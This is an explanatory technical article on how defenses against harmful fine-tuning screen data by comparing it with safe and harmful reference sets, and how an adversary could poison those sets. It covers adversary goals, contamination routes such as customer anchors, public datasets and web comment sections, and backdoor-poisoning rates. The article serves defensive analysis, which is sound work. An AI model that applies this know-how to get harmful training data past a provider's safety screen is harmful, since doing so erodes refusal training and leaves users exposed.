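# Poisoning the reference sets that distribution-level safety defenses depend on

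## What are the reference sets that safety defenses compare training data with?

A reference set is a fixed collection of examples that a safety defense treats as known to be safe or known to be harmful. Companies that let customers further train a language model on their own data can use reference sets to screen that data, keeping examples that resemble the safe set and removing those that resemble the harmful set. An adversary who gets samples into either set can therefore change which examples the model is trained on.

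### Harmful fine-tuning

Near the end of a language model's training, developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset, often a few thousand pairs of a prompt and a response, to make the model better at one job, such as summarising conversations or answering legal questions. The same updates can also make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, and it takes little data. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained six open models on 100 harmful pairs each. The models refused 91% to 100% of a set of harmful requests before this training, and none refused more than 6% afterwards.

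A real submission would more likely mix the harmful pairs with ordinary ones, which does not necessarily make them less effective. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 100 harmful pairs into 1,000 examples of dialogue summarisation and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. The share of harmful test requests that the model complied with rose from 4% to 98%. The effect depends heavily on the kind of harm, since 100 examples from a milder collection raised the share to only 16%.

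In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) found a more gradual rise in harmful responses when they varied the harmful share of a 1,000-example dataset. Their model, Qwen-3.5-4B, gave harmful responses to 35% of test prompts before fine-tuning, 42.5% when 5% of the data was harmful, and 54.6% when half of it was. The two teams used different training recipes and different judges of harm, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both found that harmful responses increased with the share of harmful data.

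Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data contains no harmful examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two open models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning only on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code, and with still more when the data also included harmful samples. Researchers only partly understand why ordinary data has this effect, and the effect is a problem for anyone trying to clean a dataset by looking for bad content.

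### Scoring one example, or the whole dataset

Screening means checking a dataset before training on it and removing, or giving less weight to, the examples that would do damage. The simplest method is instance-level screening, which scores each example independently. Content classifiers work this way. When Hu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to screen a fine-tuning mixture that contained explicitly harmful examples, the fine-tuned model still complied with 75% of harmful requests. With Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, it complied with 7%. Llama Guard was much less effective when they tried 100 subtler examples, which weaken refusals without being openly harmful. Compliance averaged 75% with no screening, 53% after Llama Guard and 29% after OpenAI's tool.

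*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also notes that toxicity detectors can catch explicitly harmful examples but tend to miss benign ones that degrade safety. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), describes datasets in which no single example looks suspicious but the collection as a whole still erodes a model's safety training.

Some instance-level scores work better than toxicity. Hu and colleagues propose one that uses the gradient an example would produce in training to estimate whether learning from it would push the model towards complying with a held-out harmful prompt. Filtering by that score reduced compliance to 1% for both the explicit and the subtle examples. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop single tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole examples, because harmful and useful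 material often appear in the same example.

Distribution-level screening instead compares the distribution of the whole fine-tuning set with that of a safe set, a harmful set, or both. An example's score depends on the other examples in the dataset as well as on its own text. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026), the most relevant case here, weights examples so that the fine-tuning set moves closer to a safe set and further from a harmful one. On a general instruction dataset of 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, plain fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B led to a harmfulness score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the push-pull method the score was 0.197, the lowest of the ten approaches compared. The ten did not include the gradient score of Hu and colleagues, so these results don't show whether comparing whole datasets works better than a good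 method of scoring each example separately.

### Embeddings, optimal transport and MMD

To compare sets of texts, a defense first converts each text into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a model uses to represent it. Texts that the model represents similarly have embeddings that are close together. The push-pull method feeds each prompt and response to the safety-trained model, before any fine-tuning, and takes the vector from the last layer at the last token. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but one dimension is enough to illustrate the next step.

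Suppose three fine-tuning examples lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and three safe examples lie at 1, 2 and 3. An instance-level check might measure the distance from each fine-tuning example to its nearest safe example. These distances are 1, 0 and 0, which average one third, so the dataset looks close to safe. The safe example at 3 doesn't affect this result because it isn't the nearest neighbour of any fine-tuning example.

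Optimal transport brings that example back in. The optimal transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least total cost of moving the mass of one distribution onto another. Each of the three points carries a third of the mass, and each safe point has to receive exactly a third. The cheapest plan shifts every point one step to the right, at a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = 1.$$

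Leaving the mass at 1 and 2 in place and moving the mass at 0 to 3 requires the same total movement. No plan requires less, because some mass has to fill the place at 3.

In general, suppose point $i$ of the first distribution has mass $a_i$, point $j$ of the second has mass $b_j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit of mass between them. Then

$$\mathrm{OT}(P,Q)=\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij}=a_i,\ \ \sum_i T_{ij}=b_j .$$

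The table $T$ is the transport plan, where $T_{ij}$ is the amount of mass moved from $i$ to $j$. The column constraint, $\sum_i T_{ij}=b_j$, requires every reference example to receive its full share of mass, however unusual it is. For the cost $C_{ij}$, the push-pull method uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and not on their lengths.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the same clouds by average similarity. It is the distance between the average feature vectors of two distributions under a similarity function called a kernel. In practice nobody has to write the feature vectors down, because the squared MMD equals the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. Take a kernel that gives 1 for identical points and halves with every step of distance. For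 the points above, the average similarity is 0.611 within each set (counting each point's similarity to itself) and 0.514 across them, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.611+0.611-2\times 0.514 \approx 0.194,$$

and the MMD is about 0.44. Two identical sets would give zero.

The two measures behave very differently when the sets are far apart. If the three safe points move to 100, 101 and 102, the transport distance rises to 100, but the MMD reaches only about 1.1 because similarity across the sets cannot fall below zero. Moving the points to 1,000 would hardly change the MMD.

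### Who assembles the sets

The safe set, of size $N_s$, usually consists of examples of the customer's own task. The push-pull method requires a few dozen verified examples, and its experiments use 50. The harmful set, of size $N_h$, is larger and more general, with 5,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and responses with safety labels. The safe set can be small because examples of one task resemble each other, and in the experiments 10 to 50 of them gave nearly the full benefit. Harmful text is far more varied, so the harmful set has more to cover, and the benefit kept growing with its size.

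Other methods use similar reference sets of quite different sizes. He, Xia and Henderson's *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), an early study of why benign data breaks safety, used 10 harmful examples and safe answers to the same 10 prompts as anchors, the usual word for single examples in a reference set. The study ranked ordinary data by closeness to the harmful anchors and distance from the safe ones, which identified benign examples that did unusual damage. *DataShield* (2026) describes a defense that uses 100 safe and 100 unsafe references, five pairs from each of 20 categories of a public dataset, to estimate safe and unsafe directions in a model's internal representations. Li and colleagues train one scoring model on a harmful reference dataset and another on a task dataset.

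Some defenses leave the submitted data unchanged and use trusted examples to steer training. Entesari and Fazlyab limit how far a model may drift on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labeled "safe". *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only eight harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and one standard refusal that the model must keep giving. Even the gradient score of Hu and colleagues needs a held-out harmful prompt for comparison. Most of this field therefore depends on trusted examples, but distribution-level defenses do so unusually directly because the data has to match those examples.

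Reference sets appeal to providers because someone can read 50 examples, while nobody will read 5,000 for every customer. But the provider then has to trust the small reference sets instead of the large fine-tuning set. Each anchor in a safe set of 50 carries 2% of the mass that the fine-tuning set has to match, compared with 0.02% for each anchor in a harmful set of 5,000.

An experiment in the push-pull paper suggests how much the defense depends on its safe set. It replaced the 50 task examples with general safe examples from BeaverTails and left the rest of the method unchanged. The harmfulness score rose from 0.197 to 0.543, worse than the 0.426 from fine-tuning with no defense. Nobody had tampered with the BeaverTails examples, but they did not fit the task. Swapping the harmful set for a different one hardly changed the result (0.194). The paper lists the method's dependence on the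 quality of both sets as a limitation.

### What an adversary could want

An adversary who can place samples in a reference set might have either of two goals. The first is to get harmful examples past the screen, so that the fine-tuned model stops refusing harmful requests. This requires harmful training examples to look close to the safe set, or no longer close to the harmful one. The second is to get useful examples rejected. The model then learns its task badly, and the provider may decide that the screen hurts performance too much and switch it off. This requires ordinary task examples to look harmful, or unlike anything in the safe set.

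When a defense keeps a fixed share of the data, getting useful examples discarded can also get harmful ones kept. The push-pull experiments keep 4,000 of 5,000 examples, 500 of which are harmful. A perfect ranking would discard all 500 harmful examples and the 500 least valuable useful ones. Each additional useful example discarded means that one more harmful example is kept.

Either aim involves poisoning a reference set. This differs from poisoning the training data, which is the attack these defenses are meant to stop. Tian and colleagues describe the usual division of control, in which the customer writes the entire submission, all of which may be harmful, while the provider independently chooses the trusted prompts and controls the training procedure. In their experiments, 300 harmful pairs raised average compliance with harmful coding requests from 52% to 95% across five undefended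 models, and their defense reduced it to 23%. The defense assumes that its eight trusted prompts are clean. An adversary who poisons a reference set breaks this assumption, and may do so without changing the submission.

The literature uses similar mathematics for harmful samples in fine-tuning data and planted samples in reference sets, so the two are easy to confuse. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) describes fine-tuning data with the Huber contamination model, a standard model in robust statistics that treats a dataset as a mixture of clean and bad samples. The bad samples in that paper are in the data being examined. The same model can describe a safe set with planted anchors, but the fraction is then the planted share of the safe set. Here $h$ is the harmful share of the fine-tuning set, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the safe set that an adversary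 controls, and $\eta$ is the corresponding share of the harmful set. If 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples are harmful, $h=10\%$, and if one of 50 anchors in the safe set is planted, $\varepsilon=2\%$.

An adversary needs only access to a reference set to get useful examples rejected, but letting harmful examples through also requires that the fine-tuning set contain some, whether the adversary or a careless customer put them there. A poisoned reference set affects every dataset that the provider screens against it, whereas a poisoned submission affects only the model trained on it. Poisoning a safe set drawn from a single task may affect only one customer, but a provider could use the same public harmful set for all its customers.

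## How does a defense turn a safe set and a harmful set into a weight for each example?

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Wang, Li et al., ACL 2026) presents Safety Optimal Transport, a push-pull method that gives each fine-tuning example a weight. The weight determines whether the model trains on that example and how much it counts. The first stage learns the weights, and the second drops the examples with the lowest weights and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

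### Pull and push

If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of two examples, the cost of moving one unit of mass between them is their cosine distance,

$$C_{ij}=1-\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The model's parameters stay fixed during this stage, so the method only has to compute each embedding once.

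The fine-tuning set then becomes a distribution with adjustable weights,

$$P(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} w_i\,\delta_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where $\delta_i$ is a unit of mass at example $i$. At the start every example has the same weight. The safe set gives another distribution, $Q$, and the harmful set gives a third, $M$. The weights in $Q$ and $M$ are equal and never change, so each safe anchor always carries $1/N_s$ of the mass of $Q$. The method looks for the weights that solve

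$$\min_{w}\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w),Q)-\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w),M).$$

The first term is the pull, which is small when the weighted data is close to the safe set. The second term is the push. It is subtracted, so the objective falls as the weighted data moves away from the harmful set. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues use 0.5 and found that safety got much worse at higher values.

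Suppose the fine-tuning examples lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the safe anchors at 1, 2 and 3, and the harmful anchors at −2, −1 and 0, with ordinary distance as the cost. With equal weights, the transport distance is 1 to the safe set and 2 to the harmful set, so the objective is $0.5\times 1-0.5\times 2=-0.5$. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the example at 0 to the example at 2 reduces the distance to the safe set to 0.8 and increases the distance to the harmful set to 2.2, so the objective falls to −0.7. The optimiser keeps making changes of this kind to lower the objective.

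### Learning the weights

Every change in the weights requires two new transport plans, one for each reference set. Exact plans are slow to compute, and they can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes it hard to improve the weights in small steps. The method therefore uses a smoothed form of transport that favours spread-out plans:

$$T^{*}=\arg\min_{T}\ \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}-\tau H(T),\qquad H(T)=-\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\ln T_{ij}.$$

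The entropy $H$ is larger when the plan spreads its mass over many pairs, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the smoothing. The solution has the form $T_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\tau}\,v_j$. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds it by rescaling the rows to add up to the example weights, then the columns to add up to the anchor weights, and repeats both steps until the row and column sums match these weights.

The experiments use $\tau=0.1$, so before any rescaling, a pair gets 37% as much mass as one whose cosine distance is 0.1 smaller. An anchor therefore receives mass from several nearby examples, not just the nearest one, but its full share must still come from some of the examples.

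Once it has both plans, the method computes how the objective changes with each weight and takes a gradient step. It represents the weights as a softmax of unconstrained numbers, which keeps them positive and makes them add up to 1. In the experiments, the optimiser takes 250 steps, each with 200 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples and all the anchors, so each example is used in ten steps on average. This stage takes about 11 minutes, compared with 34 for fine-tuning.

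Stopping early matters because the objective has extreme solutions. Without smoothing, the pull alone would match each safe anchor entirely to its closest fine-tuning example, so at most 50 of the 5,000 examples would have any weight. Transport distance is convex in the weights, so it is largest at a corner, where a single example has all the weight. The push alone would therefore put all the weight on the example with the greatest average distance from the harmful anchors.

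The learned weights are far from either extreme. Wang and colleagues plot them on a scale where the average is about 1. Harmful examples have a mean weight of 0.77 and safe ones 1.01. If the model trained on all 5,000 examples with those weights, harmful examples would still make up 7.8% of the total weight, down from 10% with equal weights.

### From weights to a training set

With such a narrow gap, the weights are mainly useful as a ranking. The method keeps the $K$ examples with the largest weights, 4,000 out of 5,000 in the main experiments, and discards the others. It then rescales the weights of the examples it kept,

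$$w'_i=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{j\ \mathrm{kept}}e^{w_j}},$$

and multiplies each example's training loss by $w'_i$. The training itself uses LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters alone.

The rescaling does little to separate safe examples from harmful ones. On the plotted scale, a typical safe example and a typical harmful one differ by 0.24, which gives the safe example 1.27 times the weight of the harmful one. If the formula applies to weights that add up to 1, each weight is around 0.0002 before rescaling, and the rescaled weights are practically equal. Either way, a harmful example that makes it into the top 4,000 has nearly as much influence on the model as a safe one.

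The choice of $K$ also limits what the ranking can achieve. When more than 20% of the fine-tuning set is harmful, keeping 80% of it means keeping some harmful examples, however good the ranking is. Wang and colleagues report that a combined score for safety and helpfulness still stayed near 0.8 when they raised the harmful share and when they varied the share of data kept from 10% to 90%.

### Selectors with one reference set

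Several earlier methods choose training data by comparing it with a single reference set. The simplest is DSIR, short for data selection via importance resampling, which relies on word frequencies. As Shen, Chen and colleagues explain in *SEAL* (2024), DSIR fits one model of word and phrase counts to the safe set and another to the fine-tuning set. It then scores each example $x$ by the ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{safe}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{fine\text{-}tuning}}(x)},$$

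which is high when the example's phrases are more typical of the safe set than of the data under screening. Examples with higher ratios have a better chance of selection. DSIR needs no language model for this, and in Wang and colleagues' timings the selection took five seconds.

SEAL, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, uses training loss instead. It looks for weights such that a model trained on the weighted fine-tuning data also fits the safe set well. If $\ell(\theta;x)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $x$, and $s_1,\dots,s_{N_s}$ are the safe anchors, the problem is

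$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j}\ell(\theta^{*}(w);s_j)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta^{*}(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i).$$

To solve it approximately, SEAL trains two copies of a model. The first trains on the safe set and the weighted fine-tuning data together, and the second trains only on the weighted fine-tuning data. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example probably conflicts with the safe set, so SEAL lowers its weight. To save compute, the experiments leave out the second copy and treat its loss as close to zero.

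*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which learns the weights while it trains the final model. Its safe set consists of harmful prompts with safe answers, 1,000 of them in most experiments. The model trains on this set and the weighted fine-tuning data at the same time. An example's weight rises when its loss is below the weighted average and falls when it is above. Harmful examples tend to have a higher loss because they contradict the safe answers.

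BDS depends completely on that safe set. When Hu, Shen and colleagues removed it, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.2% to 77.9%. BDS also trains the final model on the safe examples, so they affect it more directly than anchors do in Safety Optimal Transport. There, an anchor only changes the weights of other examples, so a planted anchor can do damage only by causing other examples to be included or excluded.

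### How the selectors compare

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on fine-tuning sets that were 10% harmful, with 50 task examples as the safe set. The harmful fine-tuning examples came from Anthropic's red-teaming data and the harmful anchors came from BeaverTails, so the two had different sources, as they would in practice.

After fine-tuning, the model answered 1,000 unseen red-teaming prompts. The harmfulness score is the share of answers that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged harmful. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on general instructions (SlimOrca), news classification (AGNews) and two mathematics datasets.

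| Method | SlimOrca | AGNews | MetaMathQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 | 0.291 | 0.371 | 0.403 |
| Random 80% of the data | 0.360 | 0.239 | 0.399 | 0.482 |
| DSIR | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| SEAL | 0.361 | 0.288 | 0.295 | 0.392 |
| BDS | 0.648 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.132 |
| Safety Optimal Transport | 0.197 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.074 |

Safety Optimal Transport had the lowest score on every task, but DSIR came close. On SlimOrca, DSIR achieved more than four fifths of Safety Optimal Transport's improvement using word counts from 50 task examples. DSIR lowered task performance more, at least on AGNews, where its model's accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 85.9% for Safety Optimal Transport and 87.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

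Results on other models were similar. For Qwen3-8B on SlimOrca, Safety Optimal Transport reduced the score from 0.649 to 0.166, and DSIR to 0.168. For the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the scores were 0.690 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.275 with Safety Optimal Transport and 0.320 with DSIR. On legal questions with Llama-3.1-8B, Safety Optimal Transport had a wider lead over DSIR, with scores of 0.105 and 0.175, compared with 0.259 for ordinary fine-tuning.

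The results for random selection suggest that the scores are noisy. Dropping a fifth of the data at random leaves the harmful share at about 10%, yet it changed the score by between −0.066 and +0.079. The tables give one figure per setting and no error bars, so differences of a few hundredths don't mean much.

SEAL and BDS both did far better in their own papers. In Shen and colleagues' main experiments, SEAL had about 112,000 safe examples, compared with 50 in the table. With GPT-4 as the judge, the SEAL model's answers to harmful requests were preferred to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model 69% of the time, compared with 54% for DSIR. The smaller safe set may explain SEAL's weak results in the table. It's a less likely explanation for BDS, which kept harmful answers below 2% in its own tests with only 100 safe examples.

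DSIR's results changed in the opposite direction. Hu, Shen and colleagues used DSIR to screen film-review sentiment data that was 10% harmful, with their own set of safe answers to harmful prompts as the reference. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 56.1% of test prompts, compared with 33.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. DSIR also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the other three tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary model had extra safety training first and the DSIR model may not have. But DSIR worked well with 50 examples of the task and badly with 1,000 safe answers to harmful prompts, so the choice of reference set seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

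### Which parts matter most

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Safety Optimal Transport one at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B on SlimOrca. Another language model rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.197 | 3.895 |
| Pull only | 0.224 | 3.780 |
| Push only | 0.441 | 3.779 |
| Ranking without reweighting | 0.205 | 3.834 |
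| Reweighting without ranking | 0.377 | 3.745 |
| General safe set | 0.543 | 3.816 |
| Different harmful set | 0.194 | 3.836 |
| No defense | 0.426 | 3.764 |

The pull alone gave 88% of the full method's improvement, while the push alone gave none. The difference comes from how each version ranked the examples. As the push-only version discarded more data, the share of harmful examples it had caught rose in a roughly straight line, as it would with a random ranking. The pull-only version had caught most of them by the time it had discarded a fifth of the data, and the full method had caught nearly all of them well before that.

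The push is more useful for harmful text that looks like an ordinary task. One example was an instruction to convert a list of explicit sexual terms to lower case. The pull-only version gave it a high weight because it looked like a normal formatting exercise, but the full method gave it a low one. The push also makes mistakes when used without the pull. It gave a low weight to a refusal to reveal a singer's home address, presumably because refusals and harmful requests are often about the same topics.

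The safe set doesn't always matter more than the harmful set. Li and colleagues, whose method drops single tokens, found that their task-trained reference model didn't improve safety without the one trained on harmful data. In that design, poisoning the harmful data might be the better attack.

Discarding examples mattered much more than reweighting them. The ranking alone scored 0.205, close to the full method, while the weights alone scored 0.377. This fits the narrow gap between the learned weights. An adversary's planted anchor therefore only has to raise a harmful example's weight slightly, enough to put it above the cutoff.

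The general safe set may have done so much damage because BeaverTails contains many safe answers to harmful prompts. Their embeddings may be closer to red-teaming data than to SlimOrca's ordinary instructions, in which case the pull toward the safe set would favour the wrong examples. The harmful anchors also came from BeaverTails, so the pull and the push may have partly cancelled each other out. DSIR's failure with a similar safe set is consistent with this explanation.

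With the general safe set, helpfulness was 3.816, slightly higher than with no defense, even though more than half of the answers to red-teaming prompts were harmful. A provider that checked only how well the model did its task would not have noticed the harmful answers.

Since as few as 10 task examples were nearly enough, a handful of anchors can determine the ranking of thousands of examples.

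### Contaminated reference sets

Wang and colleagues point out that the method treats both reference sets as fixed, so protecting against new attacks would require new harmful anchors. Each update is another chance for bad samples to get in.

DualSelect, the method in *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces fixed references with a changing selection. It repeatedly chooses the safety examples that conflict most with the current task, then keeps the task data that is compatible with them. This might avoid the mismatch that made the general safe set so harmful. But it also lets the customer's data influence which references the defense uses, and a planted reference that conflicted strongly with the task might be more likely to be chosen.

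Wang and colleagues don't test Safety Optimal Transport with planted samples in either reference set, and no later published work seems to either. The closest evidence is the experiment with the general safe set, which replaced all 50 anchors at once. If harmfulness rose linearly from 0.197 to 0.543 as the anchors changed, each wrong anchor would add about 0.007, too little to detect in a single run. But there is no particular reason to expect a linear rise, and an adversary would choose anchors that do more damage than ones that simply match the task poorly.

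## How could bad samples get into a reference set?

A planted anchor can do damage only if it reaches a source the provider uses and passes any checks the provider makes. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors as points where poisoned samples can enter training data. Reference sets draw on similar sources and on the customer's own examples. Bad samples can also get in without an adversary, because people and models sometimes mislabel text.

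| Route | Set it reaches | Who controls the text | Who labels or approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | Either | No adversary needed | Annotators or a model |
| Customer's own data | Safe set | The customer | The provider |
| Public safety datasets | Mostly the harmful set | Red-teamers, chatbot users or a model | The dataset's annotators |
| Web-scraped pools | Either | Anyone who can post online | Automatic filters |
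| Text from another model | Either | Whoever trains and prompts the model | A model or human reviewers |

Most of the evidence on these routes concerns training corpora, not reference sets. Nobody seems to have published data on how often planted samples reach the reference sets of a fine-tuning screen, so the available rates only suggest what is plausible.

### Labelling errors

Honest mistakes set a baseline level of contamination. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched for labelling errors in 11 datasets built from public collections of comments and conversations. Their algorithm compares each example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and flags the examples whose neighbours disagree most. It flagged 6.96% of the labels in BeaverTails, which supplied the 5,000 harmful anchors in the push-pull experiments,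 and 4.46% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a related collection. In one BeaverTails error, annotators had marked as unsafe a response that refused to help someone hack Amazon.

Two Anthropic collections had higher rates, 12.36% for Red-Team and 15.11% for Harmless, but the way Zhu and colleagues prepared the data probably inflated both. Harmless only records which of two conversations is less harmful, so splitting the pairs can leave a harmful conversation with a harmless label. For Red-Team, Zhu and colleagues cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the whole conversation's label, so a harmless opening could be labeled harmful.

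At the BeaverTails rate, a random sample of 5,000 examples labeled harmful would include about 350 safe ones, so η would be about 7% with no adversary. The push-pull method worked when its anchors came from this dataset, so it can apparently tolerate scattered errors at about that rate in its harmful set. The general safe set that made the method worse than no defense also came from BeaverTails. Three or four of its 50 anchors may have been unsafe, though that seems too few to explain the whole failure.

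The true error rate could be quite different. To test the algorithm, Zhu and colleagues asked human annotators to recheck 2,000 online comments, half of which it had flagged. The annotators rejected the original labels of only 415 of the 1,000 flagged comments, but also of 189 of the 1,000 unflagged ones. Since the algorithm flags about 5% of these comments, people would apparently reject about a fifth of all the original labels. Whether a comment is toxic is probably more debatable than whether a chatbot's answer is unsafe, so BeaverTails may have a lower error rate.

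A more recent check gave a figure close to 7%. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had two language models relabel 150 examples from six safety benchmarks under each benchmark's own policy. Their agreement with the released labels was 0.89 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because about half of the examples were harmful, these scores mean that each model disagreed with around 6% of the labels. Only 25 of the examples came from BeaverTails.

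Careful annotators also disagree. *RSafe* (2025) reports that the 12 annotators of Aegis, another safety dataset, agreed 74% of the time. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators used a single written policy to judge answers to nine kinds of adversarial prompt. They were unanimous on 88% of the answers on average, but on only 64% for one indirect kind of attack. Policies also differ, so a provider that copies a dataset's labels also copies the policy behind them. For example, one benchmark labels an answer recommending cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes as safe, while the *CourtGuard* policy treats it as dangerous misinformation.

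Misreading a label can do far more damage than ordinary labelling errors. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, examined two datasets that pair a "chosen" answer with a "rejected" one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer answer, but a judge model found 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful, and the judge found 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. A provider that used PKU-SafeRLHF's chosen answers as its safe set and HH-RLHF's rejected answers as its harmful set would get both sets mostly wrong.

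### The customer's own data

The most direct way for bad samples to enter the safe set is through the customer's own data. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, the safe anchors may come from the same customer whose data they help screen, and the experiments assume that someone has verified the anchors correctly.

Suppose that a provider draws candidate anchors at random from a submission and discards those that a checker flags as harmful. If the checker misses a share $m$ of harmful examples and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, the contamination fraction of the resulting safe set is, on average,

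$$\varepsilon=\frac{h\,m}{h\,m+(1-h)(1-f)}.$$

With no check, ε would equal $h$, so a submission that is 10% harmful would put about five harmful examples in a safe set of 50. Hu measured both error rates for several models on seven safety benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini missed 19.4% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe ones, for an ε of 2.3%, or about one anchor in 50. The open model OLMo-2-7B missed 54.1% of harmful examples, for an ε of 6.2%, or about three anchors in 50.

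A person who reads all 50 examples should catch most of the openly harmful ones. But an adversarial customer would submit examples that reviewers tend to miss, so reviewers may miss more than their average error rates suggest. An attack may also work without any reviewer error, because anchors can be largely harmless and still rank the data badly, as the general safe set showed.

### Public safety datasets

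Harmful sets usually come from public collections, where the provider has no control over who wrote or labelled the text. Being able to download a collection doesn't mean being able to add to it, though. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the prompts in the BeaverTails test set came from earlier safety datasets, the model Alpaca-7B wrote the answers, and human annotators labelled the pairs. To insert a bad sample, an outsider would have had to plant a prompt in one of the earlier datasets or work as an annotator.

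Outsiders could add text to other collections more easily. The ToxicChat test set contains 2,853 prompts that people typed into a public chatbot, so any user of the chatbot could have supplied text. But an automatic toxicity scorer and human annotators assigned the labels, so a user could have got a harmless prompt into a harmful set this way only if it was mislabelled.

Anthropic's Red-Team collection gave its contributors more control. According to Zhu and colleagues, red-team members held conversations with a chatbot on harmful topics and supplied their own evaluations. A dishonest member could have written an ordinary conversation and rated it as harmful. There is no sign that anyone did this, and one person's share of the collection's about 40,000 conversations would probably have been small.

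Problems in a public dataset can spread widely before anyone documents them. Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless data in 2022. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset, found quality problems, and reviewed the 100 most influential papers that cite it. A sample planted in a popular set of harmful examples could likewise reach every provider that copied the set.

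### Web-scraped pools

A provider could also take anchors from scraped web text. Research on poisoning such text concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge corpus of mostly web text. Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that adversaries could get content into these corpora by buying web addresses that a dataset still pointed to, or by editing Wikipedia.

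Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied ordinary comment sections instead. They estimated the probability that a comment aimed at a random crawled page would end up in a curated corpus, as the product of three stages:

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013.$$

The first number is the share of pages with a comment section, which they measured on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with planted questions and answers, and ran software that extracts plain text from web pages, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The last number is the share that passed three sets of filters in turn. The format, language and quality filters passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the comments that reached them.

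The result, about 0.13%, is the probability of success per page attempted, not the share of the finished corpus that would be poisoned. An adversary who tried only pages with comment sections would succeed about 4% of the time. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live websites, where spam protection might have stopped some comments, and they tested only one openly published set of filters.

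Even a low probability can be enough to poison pretraining. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

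That result doesn't carry over directly to reference sets. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, but an anchor's influence on a transport distance depends on its share of the set. If a provider drew 50 anchors at random from a billion documents, of which 250 were poisoned, it would almost certainly get none of the poisoned ones. The same 250 documents would make up 5% of a harmful set of 5,000.

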